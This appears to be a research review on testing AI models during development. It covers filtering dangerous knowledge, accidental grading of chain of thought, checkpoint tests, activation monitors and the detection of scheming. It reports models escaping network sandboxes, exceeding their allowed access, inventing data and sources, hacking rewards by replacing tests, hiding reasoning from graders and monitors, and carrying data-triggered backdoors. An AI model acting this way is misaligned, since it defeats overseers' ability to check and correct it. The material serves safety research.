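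*Shallow Beliefs* also tried to protect a model by training it on synthetic documents to implant a belief. Tests of the model's behaviour suggested that it had absorbed the belief, but reward hacking still made it more misaligned.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Knowledge seems to be harder than bad behaviour to remove late in development. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before training some of the models, they filtered out documents containing biology that could help someone make a weapon. A program searched every document for terms on a list, and in the more selective version of the filter, a small classifier then examined the documents with at least two matches. Running the classifier took about 0.83 percent as much computation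 as training the model, and all the filtering took a day and a half on 80 chips.

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which is applied after pretraining and scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. To avoid testing real weapons knowledge, they used questions about related but harmless biology. At first, the early and late methods worked about equally well, and both greatly reduced the model's scores on these questions with little effect on its other abilities.

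The difference appeared when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two chips. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier post-training methods. Even training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

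Filtering the data before pretraining adds less than 1 percent to the computation the run requires. A developer who decides after the run that the model needs this protection must filter the data and repeat the whole run, which takes about 120 times as much computation as filtering at the start. That ratio is as large as those in most versions of Boehm's curve, even though the computation needed to go back grows only in proportion to the training completed.

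Whether a late patch is enough depends on who will hold the weights. If the developer publishes them, anyone can attempt the retraining that defeated circuit breaking. If the weights stay on the company's servers, outsiders have much less opportunity to tamper with them, and a late patch combined with safeguards outside the model may be enough. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering training data can still be useful for these models, because classifiers that screen requests are unlikely to stop every attack.

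The filtering results come from small models, well below the frontier, and from multiple-choice questions, which are a crude measure of whether someone could build a weapon. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, as it might after a web search. Circuit breaking helped against that, but no defence withstood retraining combined with supplied documents.

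Filtering also appears to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. In earlier experiments by other researchers, removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because scientific facts are precise and come from few documents, whereas a model can be abusive without precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering the pretraining data early would do much less to prevent bad behaviour than to prevent dangerous expertise.

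A newer method, described on Anthropic's alignment blog, might make it easier to decide late in development which knowledge a model should keep. The method confines certain knowledge to separate modules that the developer can switch off later, but the developer would still have to build the model that way from the start.

### When training damages the evidence

Some faults make the evidence a developer would use to find and repair them less reliable. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating or deceit. That reasoning is most informative if training never rewards or punishes what it contains. If training penalizes a model for writing that it will fake a result, the model might stop faking results, or it might only stop writing about it.

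Anthropic disclosed in its risk update that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the model's written reasoning in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). The affected episodes covered office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the final Mythos Preview, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing down its thinking.

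The test results are mixed. In one test, a model must complete a side task without a monitor detecting it. When Mythos Preview wrote long reasoning, it succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. In another test, replacing its reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase did not hurt its results, which suggests that the exact wording did not carry hidden information. Neither test isolates the effect of the error, which would require a second version of the model trained in the same way but without the error.

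Corrective training is a poor remedy for this kind of damage. Rewarding the model for honest-looking reasoning would mean training on its reasoning again, and any improvement would be hard to trust. Returning to an earlier checkpoint might not be enough either. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of previous Claude models, which had learned from earlier ones. The oldest of these models had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. To remove the influence completely, Anthropic would need clean transcripts as well as a clean checkpoint.

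In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research criticises Anthropic for taking so long to notice the error. (CoT stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning.) A smaller error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6 near the end of its training, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process then. A routine check of what the reward code could read would probably have cost very little compared with retraining even one of the three models.

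Checks before training do not catch everything. Anthropic screens its environments for opportunities to cheat and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward, but it has not measured how effective the screening is. Before training Mythos Preview, it found and fixed numerous problems, but it missed some bad environments and trained the model on them. In about 0.05 percent of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions and reach the internet, and in about 0.01 percent it succeeded and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut. Staff can correct or remove a bad environment before training, but once the model has trained in it, they have to choose between returning to an earlier point in training and patching the model.

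### Which faults become expensive

Finding a fault late costs the most when the only adequate repair is to repeat a long stretch of training. Dangerous knowledge in a model whose weights the developer plans to publish is the clearest case. Damage to the model's written reasoning is probably another, although nobody has estimated the cost of repairing it. For faults like these, even a fairly unreliable check before training can be worth running.

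The case is weaker when the model learned to cheat from a bad grader. Going back becomes more expensive with every day of training, but the developer may not need to if the corrective examples cover the situations in which the model will work. The Anthropic study is a good reason not to assume they do.

Waiting adds little to the work of repairing a model that refuses too often, has picked up a narrow habit from a small set of bad examples, or lacks an outside safeguard. The investigation may take more effort than the repair. Anthropic's work on blackmail took months, and might well have done so whenever it began. If researchers discover a problem early, they can investigate it while training continues, which avoids a possible delay to the release.

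## How well checks on early versions predict the finished model

An early check is useful only if the early version resembles the model that people will use. A team might test a checkpoint halfway through post-training and find that it can't plan a laboratory procedure but often lies to users. If the finished model turns out to be honest and a competent planner, neither result applies to it, even though both were accurate for the checkpoint.

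### What an early version lacks

Abilities generally grow with training, so tests of dangerous ability on early versions tend to be too reassuring. Early tests of behaviour can err in either direction. A weak model may fail at a deception that a stronger one would manage, but it may also break rules because it misunderstood them.

An early checkpoint also differs from the finished model in its post-training. If it has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse them, it will help with almost anything, so it looks more dangerous than the released version. It can also look less capable than it is because it can't yet answer in the expected format. Good behaviour early on can also mislead, because later training may undo it. When Anthropic used automated researchers to improve a model's alignment, it did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other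 tasks.

Testers often give an early version weaker tools and simpler prompts than users will give the finished one. The tests then underestimate what the finished model can do, and usually how often it will misbehave, since a model that can only chat has few opportunities to delete files or get around a restriction. A team can narrow this gap by building the tools early and connecting them to each checkpoint.

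Finally, an early version usually runs without the classifiers and user monitoring that will surround the product. Tests of it therefore overstate how much harmful help an ordinary customer could get from the product. They are more accurate about what a thief could do with stolen weights, which would also run without those safeguards.

### Testing a model without its refusals

A version of a model can be better for testing because it lacks protections. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the organisation FAR.AI argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that developers should test each model with and without its protections. They define a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses no request and is at least as capable as the protected model on uncontroversial subjects. Testing this model estimates the harm someone could do after getting past the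 protections by tricking the model, training away its refusals through a fine-tuning service, or stealing the weights. Tests of the protected model give only a lower limit on that harm, because attackers keep inventing methods that the testers did not try.

Even the higher estimate can be too low, because a model that never refuses will still score below its real ability if the testers' prompts are poor. Bowen and colleagues therefore recommend a safety margin.

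A pre-mitigation model need not come from early in training. If developers train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, no checkpoint has all of the model's abilities and none of its refusals, so they have to make a separate "helpful only" version. A version made from the near-final model has nearly all the training of the released model and lacks only the protections. An early checkpoint without refusals also lacks some of the abilities the team wants to measure. The helpful-only version is useful for estimating dangerous ability, but the company must then guard another dangerous model.

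The two tests together support decisions that neither supports alone. If the unprotected model has no dangerous abilities, weak refusals do little harm now, but they are a sign that the company's protections aren't ready for a stronger successor. If the model has dangerous abilities and the protected version refuses reliably, the company may be able to offer access through its own servers but should not publish the weights. If the model has dangerous abilities and the refusals are weak, the company should not release it in any form until the protections improve.

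Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models from 2024. They measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough that the models almost never refused to answer. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75 percent on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10 to 15 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied about as rarely as o1 but scored only 55 percent on knowledge. The two OpenAI models would have looked equally dangerous on a knowledge test alone, as would o1 and Claude on a refusal test alone. The researchers had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they used the knowledge scores in place of the test they recommend.

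A helpful-only version lacks some of the training that shapes how the released model treats people, so rudeness or recklessness in one is weak evidence about the other. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal mainly addresses misuse by people, and that a model that deceives its testers needs other kinds of evaluation.

### Predicting a large model from small ones

A developer can get a result even earlier by training a small model on the data intended for a large one. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) reported the most extensive public test of this method in *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 recipes for pretraining data, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, and three random starting points. For each pair of recipes, they checked whether the one that did better in a small model also did better in the largest.

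Comparing models with 150 million weights identified the better of two recipes about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Training a model of this size takes roughly 2 percent of the computation needed for the largest size, because the researchers reduced the training text in proportion to the model. Eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes did no better than ranking the recipes at one size with the same computation. Intermediate checkpoints of longer runs were as informative as finished models that had used the same amount of computation, which is encouraging for testing during training.

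The success rate varied greatly between tasks. Small models predicted the results on one set of easy science questions with a hundred-thousandth of the computation. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, only checkpoints from the largest runs did better than chance. Magnusson and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a test can rank two recipes only if the gap between their scores (spread) is larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same recipe (noise).

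The choice of measure also mattered. Two programming tests were useless at small scale when the researchers counted correct answers, because the small models got almost none right. When the researchers instead measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answer, they picked the better recipe about 80 percent of the time. The same change did not help with two mathematics tests. A safety team could similarly measure how likely a checkpoint is to produce a dangerous answer, even if it hardly ever produces one.

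A safety team usually needs to predict how capable a model will be, which is harder than choosing between two training recipes. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked at how scores on 46 tasks changed as models got better at predicting text. Scores improved smoothly enough to extrapolate on only 18 of the tasks (39 percent). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped about, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply. The last pattern is the most worrying for dangerous abilities, because every small model would pass a safety test that the large one would fail.

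Even a smooth trend may not carry over to another laboratory. Lourie and colleagues compared two earlier projects that shared ten tasks and found that the trends for three of those tasks differed noticeably between the projects. On one common-sense test, scores rose and fell in the first project but improved steadily in the second. The projects differed in details such as the model design and the number of answer choices.

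Careless tuning causes some of the trouble with small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied hyperparameters, which are settings such as learning rate that a developer chooses before training. They found no reliable trend with 4 or 16 combinations per model size and a rough one with 64. With 256, they found an accurate trend from models of only 4 to 34 million weights. Small models need a longer search because fewer combinations work well for them. At 4 million weights, 7.9 percent of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

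This should make it easier to forecast how well a model will predict text, which is what these trends measure. It helps less with safety testing. Small errors still grow when researchers extrapolate, and the largest model in the study had 268 million weights. The method also compares model designs trained on the same data, whereas many of the faults that worry safety teams come from the data.

### Watching a model's internals during training

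Ordinary benchmarks measure ability. The most relevant recent evidence on behaviour comes from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026). Researchers usually detect emergent misalignment by asking each checkpoint many questions and having another model judge the answers. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues tried to detect it during fine-tuning with less computation, using activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

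The researchers first defined seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and flattery. For each, they gave the original model instructions that embodied the trait and instructions that contradicted it, and used the average difference in activations as a direction, *d*. Every ten training steps, they fed the model 115 neutral prompts and calculated how far its average activation had moved along each direction. If the average was *h*₀ before fine-tuning and *h*ₖ at checkpoint *k*, the movement is (*h*ₖ − *h*₀) · *d*. A statistical model fitted to earlier runs turned the seven movements into an estimated rate of misaligned answers, and the monitor raised an alarm if the estimate was above 6 percent.

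The researchers tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from four open models, fine-tuned on three datasets they had not used to build it. It missed about four of the 217 checkpoints that were above the threshold (1.8 percent) and wrongly flagged about five of the 251 that were not (2.0 percent). In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behaviour changed or at the same time.

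Those detection and false-alarm rates are very good, but they mostly concern the checkpoint under test. "No later than" includes alarms at the same checkpoint as the change, so the result doesn't show how much advance warning a developer would get, or what weeks of further training would do. The 468 checkpoints also came from only 36 runs, and neighbouring checkpoints in a run are similar. Each run used just 1,000 examples and adjusted a small add-on to the model. When Nghiem and colleagues instead adjusted all the weights, the overall movement reached its full size within ten steps and stopped indicating how far the misalignment had progressed. They expect developers would need to recalibrate the monitor for a different model or training method.

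The distance a model moved along the main axis of change could be a misleading guide to how misaligned it was. Two runs of the same Llama model moved equally far, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0 percent of the time and the other 29.2 percent. The monitor could distinguish them only by using all seven measurements.

### Judging the data before training

The earliest check is on the training data, before the model is trained on it. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering the data worked well for keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. Behaviour is harder to predict from the data, because a model can pick up a habit from examples that never mention it.

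One approach uses the model's activations to assess training data. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in those activations for character traits, much like the seven above. According to Nghiem and colleagues, Chen's group used the vectors to monitor, predict and reduce persona changes caused by fine-tuning. For example, if the training examples lie further along the direction for flattery than the model's usual answers do, training on them will probably make the model more flattering. The developer can check this before training.

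Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried a related method on datasets that looked harmless but gave models odd preferences. They averaged the activations that the data produced in a model before it was trained on them, added the average to the model's activations while it answered test questions, and treated the altered answers as a forecast of how it would behave after training. The table shows how often one model, Qwen3-14B, named each item as its favourite.

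| Preference the data promoted | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast got the direction right in three cases out of four but was badly wrong about the size of the Reagan effect. It still did better than ordinary screening, as a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o both found nothing. In the four cases the researchers timed, the method took 10 to 27 percent as long as fine-tuning. However, the researchers tried a range of strengths for the added average and reported the best result. A developer who had not yet trained the model would have no outcome to compare the forecasts with, so accuracy in practice would probably be lower.

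Screening does even worse against someone trying to defeat it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers told a Claude model to write training data that would pass a monitor similar to the company's own and still make a small research model misaligned. Given enough attempts, it succeeded. The test deliberately favoured Claude, because it could practise against the monitor and Anthropic uses such monitors as only one of several defences. The result shows that data can pass the monitor and still be harmful, but not how often this happens by accident.

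Screening can also fail when nobody is attacking it, because screeners normally judge a document or dataset by itself, and its effect can depend on what else is in the training mix. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on examples of reward hacking, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. With that instruction present, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7 percent of unrelated questions, slightly above the 4.3 percent it gave before fine-tuning. When the researchers replaced most of the examples with clean ones under an ordinary instruction, the rate with the cheating instruction rose to 15.7 percent. Under the ordinary instruction it stayed at 4.5 percent, so a test without the cheating instruction would have missed the problem.

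Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the special instruction and the kind of task always appear together in the bad examples, so training can't separate their effects and mostly links the unwanted trait to the task. The clean examples contain the same kind of task without the trait, which leaves only the special instruction to explain it, and that instruction becomes the trigger for a hidden fault. A very small image classifier behaved in the same way. Trained only on the mislabelled images and their companions, it misread 9.8 percent of new digits that carried a certain mark. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images, it misread 60.5 percent.

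The language experiments used two small models and data that the researchers had constructed, and 15.7 percent is an average of the worst point in each run. It is unknown whether the same thing happens in pretraining or in full fine-tuning of a large model. But it could plausibly happen by accident if a developer trains a new model on the outputs of several specialised models. One of those models might have an unwanted behaviour, and the other models' outputs would act as the clean examples. The finding also complicates inoculation prompting, because the inoculating instruction can become the trigger.

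A developer can respond by testing the complete training mix as well as its parts. Training a small model on a sample of the mix would take more resources than reading the documents, but it could expose interactions that reading can't. The tests would have to include prompts that resemble the training data, since ordinary questions would miss a fault that only certain prompts trigger.

### What to believe after a pass or a fail

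Passes and fails on early checks deserve different amounts of weight. If 100 of 1,000 checkpoints have a certain fault, a check that detects 60 percent of faulty checkpoints and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound ones will flag 60 faulty checkpoints and 45 sound ones. A flagged checkpoint then has a 57 percent chance of being faulty, almost six times the initial 10 percent. Of the 895 checkpoints that pass, 40 are faulty, or 4.5 percent, which is roughly half the initial rate.

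Now suppose that 5 percent of the sound checkpoints acquire the fault later in training and that nobody repairs any. The chance that a finished model is faulty is then 14.5 percent if nobody ran the check and about 9 percent if its checkpoint passed. About two-thirds of the original risk remains, and about half of that comes from faults that arose after the test, which a better early check would not have found.

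If an early version can already do something harmful, that is strong evidence that the finished model, with more training and better tools, will be able to do it too. The team can start work on safeguards straight away. A pass on a test for a dangerous ability shows only that the testers could not get that version to do the task.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out the further assumptions needed to treat that pass as a forecast. The team must be looking for the right precursors, the simpler abilities that a model needs before it can develop the dangerous one. It must also test often enough to see them in time. For example, testing after every fourfold increase in computing works only if the precursors appear more than one such step before the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can yet justify this assumption rigorously, because there is no method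 for predicting how large the gap between the two will be, or even whether there will be one. The sudden jumps on some of the 46 tasks support their caution.

Passing or failing an early behavioural test doesn't settle much about how the finished model will behave. A model that passes may fail after further training, and some faults become harder to see as training goes on. The rest of post-training may also turn a fail into a pass, but a team shouldn't count on it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training. The problems found included harmful behaviour in agentic tasks, which the released models still showed in simulations. An early fail of this kind justifies looking for the cause and repeating the test on the near-final model.

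## Faults that are easier to see during training than afterwards

For most faults, the finished model is better evidence than an early checkpoint. The exception is a fault that the model learns to hide, because the finished model could then pass a test that an earlier version failed and still have the fault. Apollo Research proposed training-run assessments mainly for this reason, and mainly to detect scheming.

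Apollo Research defines scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals while deliberately concealing intentions or abilities from the developer. A scheming model might, for example, try to pass its goals on to its successors. It could write good code for months, including on testers' programming tasks, and tamper with the next model's training data only when it judged that nobody would notice.

A scheming model can pass the last round of tests only if it chooses carefully when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for testers to predict what it would do elsewhere. Apollo Research expects a model to be clumsy and easy to read while it is learning to scheme, but cautious and obscure by the end of training.

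### From learning to hiding

The argument assumes that a model has to learn scheming during training. A model could in principle first think of scheming while working for a customer, but Apollo Research doubts that such a model would be both consistent in its scheming and hard to catch. The model would need a stable goal and an accurate idea of how closely people were watching it, and it probably couldn't get either from general reasoning alone.

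Reinforcement learning on long tasks is the most likely way for a model to learn to behave well in order to protect an unwanted goal from further training. Suppose a model has such a goal, and pursuing it openly earns low scores on some tasks. If the model tries behaving well to protect the goal, its score rises, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to the good behaviour.

The next premise is that this learning will leave visible traces. Behaving well for a hidden reason takes planning, and a model that is new to it should have to write out some of the plan. This assumes the developer has not trained the written reasoning to look good. If training instead brings out a villainous character the model learned in pretraining, there may be no plan to write down. Apollo Research expects such a model to misbehave in obvious ways many times before it learns what it can get away with. Apollo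 cites Anthropic's reward-hacking study, in which models that had learned to cheat also attempted sabotage.

The last premise is that further training will remove the traces. Each time a check catches the model misbehaving, training discourages that particular mistake, so the model becomes more careful to misbehave only when it seems safe. A cautious model is harder to catch with the traps testers often set, in which it seems to have a chance to misbehave unobserved.

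The model's written reasoning may also become less revealing. A model needs little thought to follow a plan that has worked thousands of times, and developers may penalise long reasoning. Training a model to give harmless answers can change how it words its reasoning. A developer who finds alarming reasoning shortly before release may be tempted to train the model on nicer reasoning. Apollo Research is less confident about these effects than it is that the model's behaviour will grow more cautious.

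The proposal gives a probability of somewhat over 50 percent that its two main claims are both true, namely that scheming, if it arises, will be detectable at some point during post-training, and that it will be much harder to detect in the final model. Two independent claims that are each 75 percent likely have a combined probability of 56 percent, so the estimate implies a fair amount of confidence in each. The estimate does not cover whether any existing model schemes, and Apollo Research writes that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in practice.

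### Whether models stop writing down what they notice

Apollo Research cites two OpenAI models as evidence that reasoning becomes less explicit. In its tests, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in 16 percent of samples that it was probably in an alignment evaluation, compared with 43 percent for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Apollo Research thinks the newer model may recognise these tests so easily that it no longer needs to say so. The system card adds that the model could instead be less aware of being tested, and the figures don't show which explanation is correct.

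This comparison is weak evidence for the premise because it involves two different models rather than an early and a late stage of the same one. OpenAI also found a change in the opposite direction in its own tests. At the same reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about how it would be graded or monitored slightly more often than GPT-5.5.

Comparisons within a single training run give mixed results. In an earlier study, Apollo Research compared an early and a late checkpoint from an experimental OpenAI run without safety training, and found that the later one mentioned being evaluated more often. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) discusses the same tendency. According to OpenAI's alignment blog, o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as capability training went on. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, such reasoning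 became much less common in some evaluations but slightly more common across the training tasks overall.

A model may write more about graders while it is learning that they matter, and less once the subject is routine. This explanation would fit all these results, but none of the measurements shows both the increase and the later decrease in a single run.

There is better evidence that models leave traces while they learn, since they do write about their graders during training, but a reviewer can't count on finding such traces. Golechha, Black and Bloom, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which a model learned to reward hack. The model's written reasoning matched what it did in the run without a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour, but not in the run with one. The penalty has no obvious connection to honesty, yet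 it may have determined whether a reader could see the cheating.

Training with a faulty reward can teach a model to cheat and also make the cheating harder to detect from its reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models trained with faulty rewards cheated on at least 59 percent of coding tasks and at least 93 percent of two other kinds of task. A monitor read the models' reasoning to identify the cheating. The researchers scored it by multiplying the share of cheating it caught by the share of honest work it correctly passed, so a perfect monitor would score 1 and one that guessed by coin toss would score 0.25. The best score was 0.34. Some models' reasoning had shrunk to short phrases that gave the monitor almost no information.

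### When earlier checkpoints don't help

Some faults may never be visible during training. Apollo Research thinks a model is unlikely to become a schemer during pretraining, but if one did, it would have no written reasoning to read, and Apollo sees no reason to expect that checks during training would find the problem. A fault could also enter in the last round of post-training, and only a late test could find it because every earlier checkpoint would be sound.

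For faults that are easy to provoke, only the final model matters. If a checkpoint used racial slurs halfway through training but the finished model does not, the earlier behaviour does not affect users, and testers can confirm that it has gone by trying to provoke it. Much ordinary safety testing looks for faults of this kind. Testing during training is useful for properties that are feasible to verify then but hard to verify in the final model.

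Like scheming, faults that a developer plants deliberately can be easier to see during training. A developer could secretly train a model to favour a sponsor, or to do AI research badly unless the user supplies a password. Testers of the finished model would have to guess the password, whereas someone inspecting the training data might find it written there. Inspection could still miss a trigger. Clarke and colleagues produced a hidden one by mixing data, and reading the examples one at a time might not have revealed it.

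Apollo Research also accepts that the argument would no longer be convincing if researchers could reliably identify a schemer from its internal activations. A developer could then examine the final model directly.

### Three levels of access

The most limited form of assessment, a checkpoint evaluation, lets outsiders test intermediate versions of a model without seeing how the developer made them. They can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run, or query the checkpoints themselves and follow up on anything strange. Apollo Research thinks developers could start running outsiders' tests right away. It would focus on signs such as power-seeking and behaving well for the sake of the score. If a model ignores instructions for a while and then improves, the improvement is probably real.

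Checkpoint evaluations can't show whether a model schemed in the tasks it was trained on. That would be more serious than scheming in a test, because training would have rewarded it. To find out, assessors need a data inspection, which covers the training examples, environments, graders and transcripts. These contain valuable secrets. Some are valuable only in bulk, so the developer can keep them on its own computers and limit how much data leaves them. Others, such as a detail of the training method, are short enough for an assessor to remember after the inspection.

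Apollo Research suggests starting with small amounts of data. The developer could pick two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and share only the data used between them, or let assessors practise on an old run. Assessors could also write instructions for an AI grader, and the developer could run it on the data and share only the scores.

In a process review, assessors read a record of how the developer responded to problems. The record exposes fewer secrets than a data inspection would, and it shows whether staff repeatedly trained away the same warning sign. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators working inside companies check alignment throughout a model's life, which could give them the access these reviews need.

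### What Anthropic found in its own transcripts

Developers already review training to some extent, and Anthropic has published one of the more detailed accounts. The company sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Mythos Preview and found that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05 percent of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent. In about 0.2 percent of episodes, the model gave itself more access to its working environment than the task allowed. Reviewers also found it inventing missing data, citing sources it had not consulted, and repeating a failed action hundreds of times.

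A review of 300,000 transcripts can find faults that an ordinary test would miss. If a fault occurs in 0.01 percent of episodes, the transcripts should contain about 30 cases. A test with 500 attempts would have only about a 5 percent chance of producing one.

Anthropic also looked for problems that the model did not put into words. Its researchers identified features, which are patterns in the model's activations that correspond to concepts such as deception or reward hacking. They flagged transcripts in which a feature was unusually active, used Claude to sort them into groups, discarded the groups with innocent explanations, and read the worst of the rest. In one case, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, and someone who saw only the finished work would have had no reason to investigate. But a feature that Anthropic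 associates with guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model considered emptying the files. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such episodes could teach a model to ignore restrictions in general.

In a small number of episodes, the activations indicated that the model was reasoning about its grader, although its written reasoning did not mention a grader. In one of these episodes, the model considered how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. Someone reading only the transcripts would have missed this, even in the middle of training.

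In its review, Anthropic found no sign of a coherent hidden goal, and everything it saw was at least roughly aimed at completing the task. It was less successful at predicting how serious the visible problems would become. It saw reward hacking that loosely resembled the later incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview, but could not tell how this would carry over to real work, and it first allowed internal use without knowing the level of risk. The importance of the reward hacking became clear only after the incidents.

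### Choosing the checkpoint that tested best

Testing many checkpoints and releasing the one with the best result can also make misbehaviour look rarer than it is. Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints that all misbehave 2 percent of the time and tests each on 500 samples. Each test should produce 10 failures on average, but the results will vary by chance. The best of the 20 results will average between four and five failures, an apparent rate of about 0.9 percent, even though the released checkpoint still misbehaves 2 percent of the time.

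The effect is larger if the company has a pass mark. If it accepts a model with at most five failures in 500, any one of these checkpoints has about a 7 percent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 74 percent.

Larger tests reduce the error. With 5,000 samples per checkpoint, the best result would average about 1.6 percent. Choosing a checkpoint by its test result is also reasonable when the checkpoints really differ, because the one with the lowest score is then likely to be among the better ones, though its score will still usually make it look better than it is.

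### Training until the warning disappears

A developer does more damage to the evidence by training on it, since a penalty for writing about cheating may remove only the writing.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to monitor a model's reasoning during training and penalised reward hacking when it appeared there. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) summarises the finding that such penalties can fail to stop the cheating and can lead the model to obscure its reasoning. Someone who looked only at the final model would see less reward hacking in its reasoning and might conclude that training had made it more honest.

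Wong and colleagues found a similar problem in a model that wrote no reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the tests that checked its code. They penalised answers that a monitor flagged as cheating. One monitor was a larger language model that read the answers, and another was a probe, a small classifier that read Qwen3-4B's activations. Qwen3-4B still learned to cheat in most runs.

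Cheating answers became more elaborate under the language-model monitor. With monitoring, 29 percent of them included an explanation after the code, compared with 5 percent without it. The monitor was slightly less likely to recognise cheating in answers of this kind, although the explanations alone made very little difference to detection.

The probe failed in two stages. The model first shifted towards forms of cheating that the probe already tended to miss. Its activations changed in a way that made the probe less accurate only after cheating had become common. A test of the final checkpoint would not reveal this order, which matters because a better probe might have solved the first problem, whereas a change in the activations could also defeat other tools that read them.

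A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would hold up when a model was trained against it. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that gave the wrong answer at random 10 or 30 percent of the time. These worked as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because the model could find no pattern in their mistakes. The experiments used a small model. For two other tasks, the researchers found better monitor designs, some of which kept cheating at the level seen before training. Training against a monitor therefore doesn't always fail, but the monitor's readings are weak evidence that the training has worked.

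Developers can also put pressure on a model's reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's discovery that some graders could read models' reasoning during training, an error like the one that affected 8 percent of Anthropic's episodes. The grader involved was used in 1.5 percent of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that its overall measure of how easy the reasoning was to monitor stayed fairly constant.

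Redwood Research mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion that serious damage is unlikely, but describes how the measure could miss such damage. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand affected episodes, and the grader marked it down each time. The model could learn to leave out that subject without changing the rest of its reasoning. The average score would barely change, but the developer would lose its most important warning. Redwood Research puts the chance that something like this happened at perhaps 3 percent.

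A rule against grading the reasoning does not remove all the pressure on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that developers may influence reasoning over several training runs by using it to find and repair environments that reward cheating. Staff who keep changing the training until the reasoning looks clean are selecting for clean-looking reasoning, even if no grader ever scored it.

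A fall in detected misbehaviour is hard to interpret. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same tools. It found this partly reassuring, because a company that detects and reports obvious misbehaviour would probably notice worse tendencies too. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks ordinary testing before release can't settle whether they have, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

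Some evidence suggests that models' behaviour can improve without their motives improving. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether models do whatever they believe their grader rewards in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. According to Apollo Research's summary, the reinforcement learning that companies use for real products increases this tendency, even as visible misbehaviour in frontier models is falling.

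### Keeping some evidence clean

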